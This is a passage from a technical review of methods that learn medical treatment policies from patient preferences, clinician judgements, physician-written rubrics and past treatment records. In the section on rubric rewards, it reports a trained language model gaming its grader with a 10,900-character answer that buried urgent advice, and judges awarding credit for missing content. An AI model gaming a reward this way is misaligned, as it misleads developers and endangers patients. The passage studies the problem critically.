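### LUQ-Learning and the back-pain trial

Latent Utility Q-Learning (LUQ-Learning) is Zitovsky and colleagues' version of the method for any fixed number of stages, treatments and outcomes. They designed their main simulation around the BEST trial (Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments), which studies chronic low back pain at twelve American sites and is expected to enrol at least 600 patients. The trial randomises everyone to one of four treatments. Patients who respond well keep their treatment. The trial randomises the others again, either to add a treatment or to switch to a new one,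 depending on how poorly they responded.

Patients in the trial answer twelve questions, each a choice between two described scenarios. They also rank three outcomes by importance and rate their satisfaction with their latest treatment from one to seven. LUQ-Learning treats all these answers as evidence about a single set of weights, which it assumes stays the same throughout.

The published results come from simulated patients, not trial participants. Zitovsky and colleagues generated patients whose true weights they knew, ran 400 simulated trials of each size, and compared four rules on new simulated patients: one that used LUQ-Learning, one that gave all three outcomes equal weight, one that aimed only to improve the last satisfaction rating, and one that used the true weights. The table shows how much each rule improved the preference-weighted outcome over the treatments the simulated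 patients had received.

| Rule | Two stages, 600 patients | Two stages, 4,800 patients | Eight stages, 600 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 0.190 | 0.303 | 1.302 |
| LUQ-Learning | 0.177 | 0.288 | 1.253 |
| Equal weights | 0.171 | 0.277 | 1.207 |
| Last satisfaction rating only | 0.116 | 0.341 | 0.506 |

With 600 patients, about the size of the real trial, LUQ-Learning beat equal weights by 0.006 points on a ten-point scale, a difference no patient would notice. Even the rule with the true weights gained only 0.019 points over equal weights, so a preference method could have improved on them very little.

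The equal-weights result is hard to explain. In the published equations, the second treatment raises one outcome by exactly as much as it lowers another and does not change the third. The plain average should then be the same whichever treatment a patient gets. A rule that maximises that average should gain almost nothing, but this one gained 0.171. Zitovsky and colleagues have released their code, and someone should rerun it before relying on the comparison.

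Surprisingly, at 4,800 patients, the rule that aimed only at satisfaction also beat all the others, including the one with the true weights. Zitovsky and colleagues describe the true-weights rule as the best performer, which doesn't match their own figures. The true-weights rule still had to estimate from the data how well each treatment works, so another rule could outperform it. With thousands of patients, asking a plain question about satisfaction may guide treatment better than using an elaborate model.

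The eight-stage figures are more encouraging, but they come from a different design, in which treatments did not push the outcomes in opposite directions. LUQ-Learning fell 0.087 short of the true-weights rule with two stages but only 0.049 short with eight, apparently because repeated questionnaires improved its estimates. The satisfaction rule got worse as stages were added. In a further single-stage simulation modelled on a schizophrenia trial, LUQ-Learning estimated preferences more accurately than Butler and colleagues' method and produced larger gains.

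### APP-RL: changing preferences and decision trees

LUQ-Learning assumes that a patient's weights stay fixed, which is a strong assumption for a chronic illness. Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy who lives in a city and would give up driving to keep a clear head, but who would make the opposite trade after moving to the suburbs. *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, had already proposed letting preferences change from stage to stage and depend on the patient's satisfaction with earlier results.

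In APP-RL, patients fill in a questionnaire at every stage. The score for a stage is

U = Φ(H)F + (1 − Φ(H))S

where F is efficacy and S is toxicity, scored so that a higher number means less harm. The method adds the scores up over the stages, each with the weight the patient had at the time.

At each stage APP-RL grows a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that a clinician can read. The algorithm tries many ways of splitting the patients into two groups, for instance by age, and estimates the average score if each group received its best treatment. It keeps the split that raises the average most, then tries to split each group again. It stops when the improvement is too small, the groups are too small or the tree has reached its maximum depth.

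No patient received every treatment, so the algorithm estimates the missing scores. It combines a model of which patients got which treatment with a model of their results, and with enough data the estimate is right if either model is. For earlier stages, it starts with each patient's actual score and adds the estimated loss from any later treatment that was not the best one. If a patient scored 0.5 and lost an estimated 0.2 from a second treatment that was not the best one, the algorithm uses 0.7 to evaluate the first treatment.

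Zhong and Wang also tested their method only on simulated patients, running 200 simulations for each setting. With one stage, two treatments and 300 patients, APP-RL picked the best treatment for 87.1% of patients, compared with 70.6% for Butler and colleagues' method. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 96.6% and 77.3%. With three treatments, APP-RL picked the best one for 83% to 97% of patients, depending on the number of patients and how preferences varied. In the hardest test, which had two stages with three treatments at each, guessing would get both choices right about 11% of the time. APP-RL got both right for 90% to 94% of patients when the best rule had the shape of a tree, and for 82% to 85% when it did not.

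These figures are weaker evidence about preferences than they seem. In the one-stage simulations, the best treatment depends entirely on two or three patient characteristics. Zhong and Wang constructed the outcomes so that the right treatment is better by the same fixed amount for everyone, whatever their weights, so two patients with identical characteristics and opposite priorities should get the same drug. The test therefore measures how well a tree can find a tree-shaped rule when the weights are noisy, and a rule of that shape puts Butler and colleagues' linear models at a disadvantage. In the two-stage simulation, the best second treatment depends partly on the patient's weighted score from the first stage, so preferences affect it only indirectly.

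A related problem with the tree is that a new patient's answers may not affect which branch that patient ends up in. In Zhong and Wang's algorithm, preferences affect the scores used to grow the tree, but the tree divides patients by their characteristics. In the example of the two painkillers, such a tree would give everyone in a branch the mild drug, for an average of 0.64, although dividing them by preference weight would achieve 0.71. Builders can let the tree divide patients by estimated preference as well, then audit it by changing only a patient's answers and checking whether the recommendation changes.

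LUQ-Learning handles preferences over several stages with more than two treatments, although Zhong and Wang write that they know of no method besides their own that does. Neither paper compares the two methods. For now, the choice between them depends on whether patients' priorities are likely to shift during treatment and whether clinicians need a flowchart.

Letting weights change also creates an incentive to shift patients' preferences. Suppose a patient starts with a weight of 0.3 on relief and will end up on the strong painkiller, which scores 0.45 at that weight. If the first treatment shifts the weight to 0.9, the same drug with the same side effects scores 0.75. A policy that maximises the sum of the scores is rewarded for the extra 0.30, although the patient is no healthier. People do adapt to illness, and their later view deserves respect, but a learning method should not be rewarded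 for changing preferences so that the same outcome scores higher. One safeguard is to also score every stage with the original weights and examine any treatment that looks good only under the new ones.

### When the trade-off is not a straight line

All of these methods use a weighted sum, so an improvement in relief from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as much as one from 0.7 to 0.8, and a gain in one outcome can always make up for a loss in another.

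A weighted sum of outcomes can misrepresent what a patient values. For example, a patient with epilepsy who wants to drive may need to be free of seizures for a set period. If the sum counts seizures, cutting them from ten a year to five is worth five times as much as cutting them from one to none, even though only the second change could get the patient's licence back.

Weighted sums also neglect compromises. Suppose treatment A scores 1 on relief and 0 on tolerability, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.45 on both. Whatever the weight, either A or B scores at least 0.5, so the policy never recommends C. Plenty of patients would choose C, because they want to avoid a terrible result on either count. No amount of questioning about weights will reveal this, but offering patients the three options will. (Some methods avoid weights altogether and return every treatment that isn't clearly worse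 than another.)

The formula also ignores how outcomes vary around the average. It treats a drug that gives complete relief to half of patients and none to the rest as equal to one that gives everyone half relief, but a patient with one chance to get back to work may not see them as equal. Zitovsky and colleagues leave utilities that depend on more than the average to future work. The 2016 dissertation proposed replacing the fixed formula with flexible curves, though these need more data because there is more to estimate.

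Even where a straight line is a fair approximation, the meaning of the weights depends on the outcomes' scales. If relief is scored from 0 to 10 and tolerability from 0 to 100, tolerability will dominate the total when the weights are equal. Zitovsky and colleagues advise putting outcomes on comparable scales and choosing ones that cover distinct things. Including both pain today and pain this week, for example, would count pain twice.

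### When the answers miss something

The other main assumption is that the recorded answers and the rest of the record account for all the effects of a patient's preferences on treatment and outcome. Among patients with the same history and answers, those who care more about relief must be no more likely to get a particular drug and must respond no differently to it.

In ordinary care, doctors often choose treatments based on preferences that are never recorded. For example, a patient tells her doctor that she can't bear to feel sedated, and the doctor prescribes something mild. If neither the questionnaire nor the notes mention her preference, the model can't account for its effect on the choice of treatment. Randomisation removes this problem, which is one reason LUQ-Learning suits a trial like BEST better than it suits hospital records.

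Randomisation doesn't stop patients from skipping doses, however. Suppose the strong painkiller gives average relief of 0.8, but the results differ between two halves of the group. Half the patients give relief a weight of 0.9, take every dose and get 0.95. The other half give it a weight of 0.3, skip doses because they dislike the side effects, and get 0.65. Multiplying the averages gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the relief part of the score, but the correct figure is the average of 0.9 × 0.95 and 0.3 × 0.65, which is 0.525. With the tolerability part added, the strong drug should score 0.645, just ahead of the mild drug's 0.64. Multiplying the averages gives it only 0.60, so the mild drug would be recommended instead.

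The error here is small, and better questions would reduce it. For example, asking about past experience of side effects would help to separate the two groups. Zhong and Wang's own simulations also violate the assumption, because they generate outcomes directly from each patient's true preference, which ten answers can't fully reveal. APP-RL still did well, which suggests that it can work despite some violation, at least when the best treatment is the same for both kinds of patient.

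Zitovsky and colleagues recommend validated questionnaires that capture stable, long-term trade-offs, because someone who has just had a bad reaction to a drug may give answers they would not give a month later. They also warn that priorities vary with culture, region and income, so a model fitted in one population may be inaccurate in another. Developers should hold back some patients' answers and check that the model predicts them. Patients don't have to answer at every stage, but skipping stages makes the weights less certain.

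### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Questionnaires take time, and hospitals already have records of what patients do. In *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to patients' behaviour instead of clinicians'. They tried to infer from attendance whether patients at a Brisbane immunology clinic preferred video or in-person appointments, using 1,026 patients' dealings with the clinic between 2015 and 2018.

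On a scale from −1 to 1, the inferred reward was −0.71 for a video appointment and −0.76 for one in person, a slight preference for video. Patients who needed an interpreter preferred in-person appointments by 0.23. The largest gap by far, 0.71 in favour of video, was among patients who paid privately, but there were only eight of them.

However, the clinic decided which type of appointment each patient got, and patients could only attend or miss it. According to the clinic's experts, about 95% of patients started in person and switches were rare. The model's estimate of patients' preference therefore rested on two options that they rarely chose between. Its predictions also count somewhat against the conclusion, because they show patients missing video appointments slightly more often than in-person ones.

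Patients' behaviour also has causes other than their preferences. A patient may miss an appointment because the bus didn't come, or stop taking a drug because they can't afford it. A system that treats this behaviour as evidence of values would wrongly learn that poor patients want less care. Clinicians can use such records to decide what to ask patients about, but the records are a bad substitute for their answers.

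### Patients who cannot answer

Some patients can't answer because they are unconscious, have advanced dementia or are too ill. A relative or other surrogate then usually tries to choose as the patient would have, a standard known as substituted judgement. A 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time. A researcher interviewed on the podcast GeriPal said some data suggest that a quarter to a third of surrogates have symptoms of post-traumatic stress, sometimes for years, after making these decisions.

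The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatment choices, then use the links between their answers and their age, sex and other characteristics to predict what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Critics objected that a statistic about similar people has nothing to do with the patient's own reasons.

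Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor (P4) that tries to meet this objection. The P4 would be a language model trained further on material by or about the individual. They report that another group's early prototype, which used somewhat different methods, reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Two of the prototype's developers had earlier criticised the P4 as technically overoptimistic.

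A score of 70.6% against 68% doesn't show that the machine is better than a relative, because the two figures come from different people answering different questions. Accuracy also depends on how much people agree. If 80% of people would refuse a treatment, a program that always predicts refusal is 80% accurate without using any information about the patient. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the developers' own page, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and another early prototype. To judge that figure, a hospital would need to know how accurate relatives and a simple majority guess would have been on the same questions.

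Language models can learn something about a patient's preferences from their earlier choices. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 some of each patient's answers and had it predict the rest. It was right about 70% of the time. In a test that varied the number of sample answers, accuracy was 53% with five, barely better than guessing between two options, and 64% with ten, after which it levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which seems to describe the same project at an earlier stage, used 50 synthetic patients based on real choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions comparing two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost.

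A smaller model may do better than a language model with the same answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to each person's 20 answers was right 82% of the time. Deciding who gets a kidney differs from choosing one's own treatment, and language models have improved since. Even so, when a patient has given structured answers, a simple fitted model, such as the latent-preference model above, is worth trying before a language model.

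Nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. Earp and colleagues note that the patient may have left no record, may die, or may recover with different views. They propose asking people who can still answer, then comparing their answers with the predictions made by the program and by relatives. Where possible, researchers should include people who are about to lose capacity and ask them again if they recover. This gives a fair comparison between methods, though a healthy person's answer about life on a ventilator may be a poor guide to what the same person would want once on one.

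The deeper objection to prediction is that consent is something a patient does, and it gives the doctor a new permission. Predicting that the patient would have said yes doesn't give that permission, even if the prediction is 99% accurate. People also often discover what they want by having to decide, and they miss that step when their choice is predicted for them.

This argument rules out using a predictor in place of asking someone who can answer. It is less persuasive when nobody can ask the patient, because a relative's judgement isn't the patient's consent either. The relative is also predicting what the patient would want, so the question is what evidence to use. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a practical danger. If a predictor became accurate enough, surrogates and clinicians might feel morally or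 even legally bound to follow it, and could no longer fall back on their own view of what is best for the patient. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the P4 proposal, told the reporter Stacey Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors should give a prediction some weight without following it blindly.

A treatment policy can use such evidence even when it gives only a range for the patient's values. Suppose the family and the predictor together suggest that an unconscious patient's weight on relief is between 0.1 and 0.5. The mild painkiller is better throughout that range, so a more exact figure is unnecessary. If the range were 0.4 to 0.9, the recommendation would depend on which value the policy assumed, and the screen should show this to the surrogate.

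Earp and colleagues also mention a suggestion from two of their commentators that comes closer to consent. A P4 could draft an advance directive, a statement of wishes for future care, while the person is still well. The person could then correct and approve it, with family present if they want.

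## Learning a reward from clinicians' judgements of care

Preference weights represent how much each outcome matters to a patient, but someone still has to choose the outcomes and decide how to score them. Preference-based learning instead starts from judgements of whole courses of care. It has three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. A judge looks at two courses of treatment, each running from the first decision to the last, and picks the better one.
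2. Fit a reward. A program searches for step-by-step rewards that add up to a higher total for the course the judge preferred, using the Bradley-Terry model to link totals to choices.
3. Train a policy to maximise the fitted reward, as if a developer had written that reward by hand.

The clinician judges the whole course of treatment, but the policy chooses one dose at a time, so the program has to estimate how much each dose contributed to the judgement.

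### A trial run on simulated patients

In *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Kamra and Liu tested the method on simulated patients with cancer and sepsis. In the cancer simulation, the policy picks one of four drug doses each month for six months. Higher doses shrink the tumour but are more toxic. Two policies each treat a copy of the same patient, and a goal set in advance determines which course is better. Under the simplest goal, survival beats death and anything else is a tie. Under another, survival still beats death, but if both copies survive, the one with a smaller tumour and less toxicity wins.

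When the goal was survival, the policy trained on the fitted reward kept 31.5% of patients alive, compared with 27.0% for a policy trained on a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. Its patients also finished with less than half as much tumour and toxicity. In the sepsis simulation, where the policy decides when to filter the patient's blood, survival rose only slightly, but the number of procedures fell by 7% to 15%.

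This study included no clinician judgements. The survival goal contains no more information than the +1 and −1 do, so the extra survivors can't be due to better values. A likelier reason is that a reward at every step is easier to learn from than a single reward at the end.

The study does show that comparisons can express priorities that a weighted sum handles badly. Xu, Kamra and Liu tried 37 combinations of weights on survival, tumour size and toxicity. Under some of the resulting policies, tumours were small or toxicity was low, but many more patients died. Comparisons can rank every outcome in which the patient survives above every outcome in which the patient dies, without using weights.

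About four-fifths of the pairs were ties. Leaving them out of the training data led to poor survival, because the fitted reward then gave very different scores to courses that had ended the same way. Counting each tie as half a win for each course fixed this.

A hospital can't treat the same patient twice. Real comparisons have to be between different patients, and that is much harder to interpret.

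### Scoring discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues worked from discharge summaries, the accounts that doctors write when a hospital stay ends. They used 25,370 intensive-care stays for sepsis at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Doctors wrote the summaries, but a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, did the judging. It gave each stay a score:

- 1 for a sudden or early death that might have been avoidable
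- 2 for death after a long or inevitable decline
- 3 for survival with severe lasting damage, or with a move to hospice or comfort care
- 4 for survival with partial recovery
- 5 for a good recovery

This scale contains its own value judgements. It ranks a slow death above a quick one, which makes sense for judging care because a sudden death may have been preventable. But when the scale is used as a reward, a prolonged death in intensive care counts as better than a quick one, and many patients would disagree. A patient who chooses to leave for a hospice will usually get the same score of 3 as one who leaves permanently dependent on a ventilator. Anyone auditing the resulting policy should read the instructions given to the language model as well as the reward.

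The model also rated each summary's relevance from 0 to 1, according to how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis.

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, independently scored 150 of the summaries. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 between clinicians. Some of this agreement is easy to reach because a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians matched 74% of the time. Agreement about relevance was lower, at 0.661 between the model and the clinicians and 0.684 between clinicians. The model therefore scores summaries much as these clinicians do when they follow the same instructions, but this does not show that the instructions describe good care.

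### One pair through the formula

Tan and colleagues pair each course with others that scored lower by at least a set minimum, and they cap the number of pairs. They don't pair courses with equal scores, which excludes many possible pairs because most stays scored 4 or 5. The simulated study suggests that including these pairs as ties is worth trying.

For a better course A and a worse course B, the program tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

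loss = w × log(1 + exp(m − (R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two courses. The weight w is the gap between their scores multiplied by both relevance ratings, so clear differences in informative summaries count most. The margin m is m₀ + α × (score gap), so R_A must exceed R_B by more when the scores are further apart. A separate penalty, λ times the average squared reward, keeps the rewards small.

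In the paper's sample summary, a patient with low blood pressure briefly needs a vasopressor, receives two stents and goes home. The model gave the summary a score of 4 and a relevance of 0.82. If it is paired with the summary of an invented patient, with a score of 2 and a relevance of 0.9, the gap is 2, so w = 2 × 0.82 × 0.9 = 1.48. The paper gives no values for m₀ and α, but if they were 0.5 and 0.25, the margin would be 1.

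Suppose the current reward gives A a total of 1.5 and B a total of 1.0. The order is right, but the lead of 0.5 is smaller than the margin, so the loss is 1.48 × log(1 + exp(0.5)) = 1.44. If training widens the lead to 2, the loss falls to 0.46. If the relevance of B's summary had been only 0.4, w would have been 0.66 and the pair would have counted less than half as much.

To widen A's lead over B, the program raises the reward for what happened in A's course and lowers it for what happened in B's. The pair doesn't show which four-hour step made the difference, so the program adjusts every step by the same amount. The combinations of patient state and dose that are common in good courses end up with high rewards only after thousands of pairs.

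Before training the policy, Tan and colleagues trim extreme rewards and squeeze the rest into the range from −1 to 1. This preserves the ranking of single steps but can reverse the ranking of whole treatment courses. For example, a course with step rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than one with rewards of 1 and 1, but after squeezing (with a scaling constant of 1) the totals are about 1.0 and 1.5. The final rewards should therefore be checked against the scores again. On the test patients, the average learned reward still rose with the score (correlation 0.63).

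### What the learned reward tracks

The table compares patients' total rewards with their outcomes. The correlations measure how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Reward | Days alive without organ support | Time until shock resolved | Death in hospital | Fluid given | Vasopressor given | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
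| Same, without relevance | 0.44 | −0.19 | −0.55 | −0.16 | −0.26 | 0.55 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Organ failure and lactate | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Early-warning score | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Learned from shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The learned reward has the strongest correlation with every outcome except death. Its correlation with death is −0.57, but because only about 15% of these patients died, even a reward that ranked every patient who died below every survivor would reach only about −0.62, unless many patients had the same reward.

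For the last row, Tan and colleagues randomly reassigned the scores among patients and fitted the reward again. The correlations almost vanished, so the fitting procedure doesn't produce them by itself. But this control can't show why the real scores are associated with better outcomes, because scores that reflected only how ill the patients were would give the same result.

Some of the other correlations partly result from the scoring instructions and the outcome definitions. The language model was instructed to consider the discharge destination, so a reward learned from its scores should correlate with it. A day without organ support is, by definition, a day without vasopressors, and shock can't count as resolved while the patient is still on them. A reward that falls as vasopressor doses rise will tend to correlate with both outcomes.

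Tan and colleagues then applied a version of the reward, fitted to the variables the two databases share, to 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. Its correlation with support-free days was even higher there (0.74), but the survival-only reward's correlation also rose, from 0.38 to 0.68. The test still shows that the reward carries over to patients in another country and an earlier period. It used no Amsterdam discharge summaries, so it did not test whether the scoring works on notes written elsewhere.

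### Good treatment or healthier patients?

Doctors already know the outcome when they write a discharge summary. A reward is supposed to score outcomes, so this is not a flaw in itself, but a doctor whose patient went home may describe the treatment as effective when the patient would have recovered anyway.

The score also covers the whole hospital stay, while the policy controls only fluids and vasopressors for up to 72 hours. In the sample summary, the patient's good outcome had a lot to do with the stents and the heart medication, but the fitted reward attributes it to the fluid and vasopressor doses and the patient's condition when they were given. The published excerpt received a relevance of 0.82, although it doesn't mention an infection.

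A larger problem is that sicker patients get more drugs. If the 48 variables miss part of how ill someone is, a high dose becomes a sign of severe illness, and the learned reward penalises high doses for that reason. Tan and colleagues found that the learned reward consistently penalised higher doses in less severely ill patients and favoured moderate treatment in the most severely ill. This is clinically plausible, but the reward would look roughly the same if doses were only a sign of severity.

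The same difficulty affects the comparison of policies. Departing from the learned-reward policy by one standard deviation more than average was associated with 0.84 fewer support-free days in the first week, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival-only policy. The analysis adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity, but only as measured at the start. For example, two patients may arrive equally ill, but one may deteriorate the next day and need a lot of norepinephrine. If the policy would have given less, that patient's treatment counts as a departure from the policy followed by a bad outcome, whether or not the drug helped.

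The paper's random policy makes this worry more concrete. A random policy picks doses without regard to the patient, so on average the distance from it depends only on the doses the doctor gave. Yet shock resolved 4.2 hours sooner for each standard deviation further that care was from the random policy, more than half the 7.8-hour effect for the learned policy. Dose levels alone therefore predict recovery even after the adjustment. Low doses may help, or recovering patients may need less, and the regression can't separate these explanations.

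Tan and colleagues used this regression because each policy had been trained on a different reward, which makes the usual estimates of a policy's value hard to compare. They claim only an association. Future versions could reduce confounding by pairing only patients who were equally ill when treatment began. Pairs from a randomised trial would be better still, because doses would have been assigned at random.

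### One patient, one course

Zitovsky and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if the reward reflected cause and effect correctly. Preference-based learning has succeeded in games and robotics, where a program can easily generate many attempts to compare, but each patient lives through only one course of treatment. They conclude that the method doesn't fit clinical trials and that its reward describes a population, not what an individual wants.

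Comparing the courses of different patients shows what kind of course the judge would rather see. This is useful, particularly where almost everyone would agree, for example that three days on a ventilator are better than thirty with the same recovery. But it doesn't establish that the second patient would have done as well on the first patient's treatment, or that either patient would rank the two courses as the judge did.

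Suppose one patient spends a month in intensive care and recovers fully, while another spends a week there and needs some help at home afterwards. On the scale above, the first would probably get a 5 and the second a 4. Someone who dreads intensive care might prefer the second course, but the reward has no input for that preference.

The objection is slightly overstated, because people can compare courses they have only read about. Zitovsky and colleagues' own method, LUQ-Learning, can use patients' choices between described scenarios as one source of evidence. Developers could ask patients to compare pairs of written descriptions of courses, then fit a reward that takes each patient's preference weights as an input, so that the totals would differ between patients. They would still need trial data or careful adjustment to find out which treatment leads to which course.

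### A language model that plans cancer treatment

The policies described so far choose from a short list of doses. A language model can recommend any treatment it can describe, and developers train it in a similar way, by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. Often another language model does the scoring, using written criteria.

Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, built a training environment from the records of 950 patients in San Francisco. The model sees one line about a patient and has five turns in which to ask for recorded facts, such as the stage of the cancer or a gene test, and recommend a first treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compares the whole attempt with what the patient's own oncologist documented. It gives scores from 0 to 5 for information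 gathering, regimen (the choice of drugs) and reasoning:

reward = (information + regimen + reasoning) / 15 − penalties

The penalties are 0.2 for a badly formatted request and 0.4 for making no recommendation. The model makes eight attempts at each patient's case, and training favours those that score above the average for that case. The most successful version compares the attempts on each score separately. Otherwise, a thorough investigation that led to the wrong drugs could receive the same reward as a careless one that led to the right drugs.

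On 142 patients kept out of training, this training raised the average reward of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.34 to 0.61. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.51 without it. About two-thirds of the small model's lead comes from the penalty for not finishing, because GPT-5.2 asked about 38 questions per patient and made no recommendation in 17% of its attempts. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on information gathering and reasoning. The small model's higher reward is therefore not strong evidence that it knows more about colon cancer.

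Four oncologists also did the exercise on 34 of the patients, averaging 0.57 against the small model's 0.60. Chen and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because there were few cases. On the regimen score, which rates agreement with the colleague who had treated the patient, the oncologists averaged 2.9 out of 5 and the trained model averaged 3.4. An equivalent combination of drugs scores slightly lower unless the model justifies it well. The score therefore partly measures resemblance to one doctor's decision, and a model trained at a single centre can learn that centre's habits. The reward doesn't take into account how the patients fared afterwards.

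The record that the model can search also has no field for patients' preferences, although Chen and colleagues list them among the things oncologists weigh. A search for the patient's goals would return whichever field looked most similar, because the search program always returns something. If an oncologist had chosen a milder regimen because the patient asked for it, the model would lose points for failing to predict that.

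### Physician-written rubrics

Other developers grade answers against a rubric, a checklist with points for each item. The best-known set is OpenAI's HealthBench. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build it and that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. One criterion, reproduced in UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, awards five points for explaining why a patient needs insulin. A companion set, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a length-adjusted score for this set because long answers can influence an automated grader.

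HealthBench uses rubrics to test models, but developers now also use rubrics as rewards in training. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produced 7,034 rubrics with the help of 111 physicians. Three physicians compared two answers to each medical question, and GPT-5.1 drafted criteria to fit the majority's choice. Physicians then revised the draft until two of them accepted it. Training a small model on the results raised its score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%.

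The physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of the comparisons, which implies that any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. They agreed with the people who had originally rated the answers 60% to 64% of the time. A majority vote hides the disagreement among physicians, and there are better ways of handling it. Choosing physicians as the judges also means that their view prevails wherever they disagree with the original raters. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173. If those hours cover every stage, physicians spent about five and a half minutes on each question, which included three comparisons and at least two reviews.

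Writing criteria for every new question is slow, so several groups have looked for faster methods. Lyu and colleagues condensed their rubrics into 119 reusable principles. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that reusable criteria train models about as well as criteria that people wrote for each case. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), three language models propose criteria and a fourth keeps only those that all three support. Two medical experts found the resulting criteria more relevant than those from a single model. *ClinConsensus* (2026) keeps physicians involved throughout. It has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of them.

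In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) used hindsight to write the rubric. A language model acting as judge receives the record of what the hospital team did next and writes criteria from it, while the model in training receives only the earlier record. The researchers left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the criteria would reflect successful care. But patients can recover despite a poor decision or die after a good one, and the exclusion also removes the patients who could show where the usual treatment fails. The researchers' small model scored 84.9% on these criteria and GPT-5 scored 77.8%, but the small model's answers were nearly three times as long. A public hospital has used the system to draft notes for more than six months.

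The extra length may be a warning sign. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a small model on the usual sum of rubric points raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on and the training had never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

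The researchers could see the cause before any training. They edited answers to 300 cases and found that naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording the answer could change it. As with weighted outcomes, a sum lets small gains make up for a serious failure. Their remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria and does nothing disqualifying, such as delaying urgent care. This brought the score on the physicians' criteria up to 36.8, still far below the 54.1 of the untrained model, which gave cautious answers that left out most of what the case-specific criteria required. Language models did all of this grading, and *MetaRubric* (2026) documents such judges awarding high marks for information that the answer doesn't contain.

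Developers who have only a little of physicians' time should therefore reserve some of it for criteria that they keep out of training. In the fever example, developers who saw only the training score would have thought they were making progress.

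## Learning from clinicians' treatment choices and overrides

Judgements and rubrics take up physicians' time, but the treatments clinicians chose for past patients are already on record. A decision-support system adds to that record whenever a clinician rejects its advice.

### Inferring a reward from past choices

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the recorded choices sensible.

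Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, tried this with patients on ventilators in intensive care. Doctors have to decide when a patient can breathe without the machine and how much sedative to give until then. Removing the breathing tube too early can cause complications, and removing it too late prolongs an expensive stay. With guidance from clinicians, the researchers wrote a reward with seven components, including vital signs within a normal range, time on the ventilator and having to put the tube back. They didn't know how much each one counted, so they searched for the weights:

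1. Choose seven weights that add up to 1.
2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to calculate the Q-values under those weights.
3. Calculate how probable the doctors' recorded actions are, assuming that P(a in state s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / the sum of exp(αQ) over all the available actions.
4. Change the weights slightly and repeat, favouring weights that make the recorded actions more probable.

The constant α sets how reliably doctors pick the action with the highest Q-value. With two actions and α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with Q-values as the scores.

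The data came from 707 admissions. The search gave a weight of 0.28 to time on the ventilator, 0.26 to normal vital signs and only 0.02 to putting the tube back. Yu, Liu and Zhao concluded that doctors care most about the first two. However, the policy trained on these weights matched 53.9% of doctors' actions in the test data, and a policy that gave all seven components equal weight matched 53.5%. Since two different accounts of what doctors value fit their behaviour about equally well, we can't tell from the records which is right. The sign of the largest weight is also unclear, because the text describes time on the ventilator as a penalty but the printed formula adds it to the reward, which would mean that doctors were trying to keep patients on the ventilator.

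It is also unclear whether the method learned from good care. The researchers excluded patients who died but kept stays in which doctors had to reinsert the tube. The learned policy matched 63.4% of sedative decisions in those stays and 44.5% in stays where the first removal succeeded.

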